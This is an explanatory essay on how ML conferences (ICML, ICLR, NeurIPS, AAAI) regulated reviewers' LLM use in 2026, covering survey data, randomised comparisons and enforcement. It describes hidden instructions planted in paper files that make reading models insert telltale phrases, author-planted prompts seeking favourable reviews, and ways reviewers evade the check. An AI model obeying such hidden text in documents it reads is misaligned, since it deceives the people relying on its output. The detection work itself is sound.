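*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers based the policy on two anonymous surveys of past reviewers. The first went to 1,100 people and received 150 replies, and several respondents asked why a complete ban was not an option. The second offered that option to another 500 people, and 74 replied. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred the ban and 30% strongly preferred limited use. As authors, about half would have required the ban. Around 40% said that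 losing AI help with writing would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing. The organisers therefore let reviewers use AI to polish their writing under Policy B, although they knew that this ruled out some detection tools.

Fewer people wanted the ban when the choice was real than the survey had suggested. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that of the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 16% chose Policy A, 34% chose Policy B and 50% would accept either. Authors required Policy A for 29% of papers, compared with half in the survey. The survey had 74 replies and a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. People with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer it.

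Policy A, the ban, nevertheless covered most reviewers, because ICML assigned it to nearly nine in ten of those who would accept either policy. Kim and colleagues' figures imply that it covered about 10,700 people, and only a quarter of them had asked for it. ICML did not assign Policy A to anyone who preferred Policy B, but it required 486 reviewers who joined late to follow Policy A without asking which policy they preferred.

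### Hidden phrases

ICML put an instruction in each paper's file, which a person would not normally see, for any model reading it to include two phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. If both phrases appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a model and copied from its answer. A person checked every flagged review in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

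Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, put the family-wise error rate, the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review, at 0.0001. Across about 53,000 reviews, that works out to a risk of roughly one in 500 million per review for an honest reviewer. No detector of AI prose has a false-alarm rate close to that low, and evidence this reliable can justify a severe penalty.

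The check flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 people who had accepted Policy A. ICML deleted these reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 of the 506 were the nominated reciprocal reviewers for those papers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for a current submission, so they did not face this penalty. ICML removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because each had more than half of their reviews flagged.

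The penalty also affected people who had broken no rule. Co-authors lost their papers along with the offender, and area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, sometimes had to find new reviewers. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, Mao (2026) reports handling 16 papers, one of which ICML rejected under this penalty.

### How many reviewers broke the rules?

The 1% figure includes reviews under both policies. Kim and colleagues later reported about 53,000 Policy A reviews, which puts the rate of detected violations among them at 1.5%.

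The true rate must be higher, because the check could catch only reviewers who gave the file to a model and copied its answer with the phrases left in. It missed anyone who rewrote the answer or pasted in only their own draft for polishing. Some models ignored the instruction, though most followed it over 80% of the time in the organisers' tests. The method was also public for almost the whole review period, so careful reviewers could avoid being caught.

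In July 2026 Kim and colleagues surveyed ICML reviewers, leaving out those the conference had caught breaking the ban. Of 732 respondents under Policy A, 22.5% said they had used a model. ICML had caught nearly 5% of Policy A reviewers, and including them suggests that about 26% broke the ban and that the check caught fewer than one in five of them.

Even that may be too low. Only about 7% of reviewers answered the survey, and winners of the conference's top reviewing award were overrepresented, though adjusting for this barely changed the result. Kim and colleagues also ran the detector Pangram on a sample of reviews.

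| Reviewer's preference | Policy assigned | Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | A | 59.0% |
| Either | A | 47.4% |
| Either | B | 37.0% |
| Policy B | B | 29.0% |

About half of the reviews under the ban therefore seem to contain some AI text. Some of that text may come from grammar checkers, which Policy A excused, but false alarms on purely human text are unlikely to explain much of the result. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Pangram classed none of the reviews written in 2017 or earlier as AI or mixed, although those reviews may have been in its training data.

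The table also shows that reviewers who asked for the ban followed it better than those who merely accepted it, which is consistent with the case for sorting. But even among those who chose Policy A, about four in ten reviews did not pass as human-written. Every reviewer also had to tick a box on the review form confirming that they had followed their assigned policy, beside a warning that they could lose their own papers if they had not. ICML assigned nobody who preferred Policy B to Policy A, so an unwanted ban cannot explain why these reviews did not pass.

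Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use in the survey often blamed the number of papers, lack of time and uncertainty about the limits. The enforcement figures are consistent with occasional lapses. The 506 reviewers had an average of 1.6 flagged reviews each, while a typical reviewer wrote about five, so either they used a model on only some papers or the check missed other reviews where they used one.

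The expected penalty was also small. Suppose the check caught 18% of the reviewers who broke Policy A, and that a reciprocal reviewer's paper had the same 27% chance of acceptance as any other. Breaking the ban would then have meant about a 5% chance of losing a paper that ICML would otherwise have accepted. A reviewer short of time might take that risk, especially one who knew how to avoid the check.

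Even with better evidence, ICML could hardly have punished everyone. If it had acted on every Policy A review that Pangram did not class as human-written, it would have had to delete about 25,000 reviews and reject the papers of thousands of reviewers it needed.

### Did Policy B reviewers keep to its limits?

ICML ran the same check on about 34,000 Policy B reviews and flagged 2.9% of them, but the organisers took no action. Policy B let reviewers give the paper to a model and ask it to polish their text, so the phrases could appear in reviews that followed the rules. Agarwal and colleagues had admitted in advance that parts of Policy B, such as the requirement to use privacy-compliant models, were not realistically enforceable. The only direct evidence of whether reviewers kept to its limits is their own reports.

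Of 425 respondents who had been under Policy B, 36.5% reported at least one use that it explicitly barred. About 24% had brainstormed feedback or questions with a model, 16% had asked it to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had asked it to identify strengths or weaknesses. Many described uses that the policy did not mention. The most common, which 41% reported, was checking a paper's technical correctness. A reviewer who asks a model whether a proof is right is arguably delegating judgement, but could also describe this as trying to understand the paper.

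The higher rate of admitted breaches under Policy B does not show that limited permission leads to more delegation than a ban. Policy B reviewers were mostly people who wanted to use AI, and under Policy A even polishing a sentence counted as a breach. A fair comparison would count how many reviewers in each group had a model judge the paper.

The rules for area chairs were even less clear. ICML told them in its instructions that generative AI is "not permitted in any form" in their work, but Kim and colleagues, who include the conference's four programme chairs, write that area chairs received no specific guidance. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 75 had used a model. If the programme chairs overlooked the ban, many area chairs probably did too.

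### The randomised comparison

ICML had said it would assign some policies at random, and Kim and colleagues published the results in September 2026. Authors had allowed Policy B for 16,877 papers. The researchers randomly switched a tenth of these papers to Policy A and compared them with the rest.

| Outcome | Switched to Policy A (1,686 papers) | Kept under Policy B (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
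| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the differences in length and in area chairs' ratings were clearly larger than chance would produce, and both were small. The extra length may partly explain the better ratings, since people tend to rate longer reviews more highly even when they are no more useful.

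Papers kept under Policy B could still have some Policy A reviewers, which would make the policies harder to compare. The researchers therefore also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who had accepted either policy to one of the two. For the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, they compared reviews of the same paper and found almost no difference in scores, confidence or area chairs' ratings. Policy B reviews were about 200 characters longer.

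The experiment is good evidence that the choice of policy barely affected which papers ICML accepted. It is weaker evidence that AI use makes no difference to a review, because people in both groups used AI. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under Policy A and 35% under Policy B. The choice of policy therefore changed the text of only about one review in eight.

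*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) compared reviews of the same conference papers and found that reviews with signs of AI help were more lenient towards weak papers. At ICLR, these reviews scored papers written without noticeable AI help about 0.25 points higher than other reviews did. If AI use had the same effect at ICML, and the policy changed one review in eight, the average score would differ by only about 0.03. The experiment could not have detected a difference that small, because its margin of error was 0.07. The policy may have changed more than one review in eight, because Pangram cannot detect when a reviewer uses a model only to understand a paper.

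Sharma and colleagues had worried that ICML's matching could amplify any such bias, since authors who use AI might allow Policy B and so get more reviewers who also use AI. The average scores show no sign of this, but the published comparison did not separate papers written with AI from the others.

Of the reviewers who had used a model, 76% said it saved time and 76% said it improved their reviews. But area chairs, who did not know which policy each reviewer was following, saw no improvement in the paired comparison. Their ratings are also an imperfect measure, since an area chair may not notice that a fluent review is wrong.

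### ICLR's disclosure rule

In 2026, ICLR had one rule for all its reviewers, who could use an AI model if they disclosed it, kept the paper confidential and took responsibility for the result. ICLR's explanation of the rule does not forbid AI-written reviews, but ICLR warned reviewers that they would be responsible for any falsehood in one and might breach confidentiality by producing it.

In November 2025, authors complained publicly about poor reviews that they suspected were AI-written. The makers of Pangram, an AI detector, estimated that 21% of ICLR's reviews were fully AI-generated. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* advises caution about this figure because detectors label some partly AI-assisted reviews as fully AI-generated. In the paper's tests, Pangram gave that label to 3.1% of human reviews that a model had polished. Polishing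 alone therefore cannot account for the 21%, though reviews that a model expanded from a person's notes may account for a larger share.

ICLR replied that it could reject the papers of reviewers who posted reviews full of false claims or invented references, and that it would use detectors only to decide which cases people should look at. According to ICLR's later account (2026), the organisers ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had classed as entirely machine-written. Area chairs treated this as one possible sign of a bad review, much like extreme brevity. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for low quality will lose their place in the pool.

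Like arXiv, ICLR acted on the quality of the work, which an area chair can judge by reading the review. However, a careless review that sounds plausible may pass, and area chairs with many papers have little time to check.

The organisers used the same approach for papers. A program looked up every reference, area chairs checked the ones it could not find, and the organisers then checked those again. ICLR rejected every paper with a reference confirmed to be invented but allowed appeals. The program raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, but at least three people looked at each flagged paper.

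The duty to disclose got much less attention. In its account of the process, ICLR did not report how many reviewers disclosed AI use or how many it penalised for hiding it.

### NeurIPS and its experiment

In 2026, NeurIPS forbade reviewers in its main track to upload papers to chatbots, to protect confidentiality, but let them use chatbots for background research. It also hid instructions in the papers, as ICML had. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the telltale phrases included "The claims of the paper", and that one reviewer found the same instruction in all four of her papers. If NeurIPS used such ordinary phrases throughout, an honest reviewer could easily write one by accident, so a match would be much weaker evidence than a match with ICML's random pairs. The organisers declined to discuss the details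 because that would make the method less effective.

Alongside this rule, NeurIPS is running an experiment that could answer the question that ICML's experiment left open. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign a volunteer reviewer to work without AI, to use a model freely through the conference's website, or to use it there with structured guidance. The experiment includes only papers whose authors consent. The website logs all of the reviewers' prompts and the model's responses, and area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which group they came from. The organisers have not yet published results.

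With these logs, researchers can study what reviewers did with the model instead of relying on reviewers' memories. But the logs do not cover other tools, so some of the dilution in ICML's experiment may recur. Volunteers may also be more interested in AI than other reviewers are.

### Reviewers' and authors' objections

Some reviewers object to the traps more than to the rules. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed eight papers for NeurIPS, told The Transmitter that he sometimes converts files to Word, which made the hidden text visible. He rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, then withdrew the rejection after finding another instruction in a second paper. His mistake was understandable, because some authors do plant instructions asking for a good review, which ICLR treats as attempted collusion. Auer also argued that setting traps on the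 assumption of bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on.

Nihar Shah, who led the ICML check, said researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it. Many were tired of receiving reviews pasted from a chatbot. Respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey also praised the check, though several thought it was already obsolete because reviewers and newer models could get around it.

Opponents of AI in reviewing often say that authors are owed a colleague's own judgement. Among reviewers who had not used a model, 62% gave the policy as a reason for not using one, 22% wanted to preserve their independence or responsibility, and 12% thought that people should do the reviewing however good models became. One wanted to treat others' papers as they hoped others would treat theirs. Authors who required Policy A got only part of what they asked for. Pangram classed 51% of the reviews of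 their papers as human-written, compared with 37% for papers that allowed Policy B.

Authors can also object that uploading their papers breaches confidentiality. Policy B required privacy-compliant tools, but the survey could not establish whether reviewers used them. Most respondents who described their subscription had a standard one, which complied only if they had opted out of letting the company train on their data. NeurIPS went further in its separate track for position papers, where reviewers had to promise not to write their reviews with AI. A model run by the conference itself would better address the privacy objection, and many survey respondents asked for one.

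Supporters of permission say that a ban mainly restrains careful reviewers. *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026* is a blog post by a reviewer who worked under Policy B and won the conference's top reviewing award. A model helped the reviewer check whether papers had compared their results fairly with earlier work, and it exposed problems the reviewer would otherwise have missed. The reviewer then had a paper rejected after a hostile review that listed more than twenty weaknesses, several of them factually wrong, and suspected that a model had written it. The reviewer argues that AI amplifies whatever a reviewer is already doing, so conferences should remove bad reviewers whether or not they use it. That would avoid the need to detect AI use, but area chairs would need time to identify bad reviewers, and Mao already found 16 papers hard to manage.

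Survey respondents who doubted that any limit could be enforced drew opposite conclusions. Some wanted a complete ban because permission for small tasks would gradually grow to cover everything. Others thought that unenforceable limits punished honest reviewers and did not stop the others. The ICML data give some support to both views. More than a third of Policy B reviewers admitted going beyond its limits, while most Policy A respondents said they had obeyed a ban that others were breaking.

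Both of ICML's policies assume that people should judge papers, and new evidence challenges one reason for this. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with reviews written by well-paid experts and rated unusually good by editors and authors. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. They also cite a comparison of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. If AI reviews are now better, forbidding reviewers to consult a model about a paper's weaknesses may make reviews worse. ICML could still keep the limit because it values human assessment for its own sake, or because authors want it.

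A conference can also provide AI reviews openly. In 2026, AAAI, another AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 54% of respondents supported a trial of labelled AI reviews at ICML, either for all papers or for authors who chose to have one, and 30% opposed using them. Authors would know which review came from a machine, and area chairs could compare it with the others. A reviewer could still submit a machine-written review as their own, but it might be detected if it closely resembled the official one.
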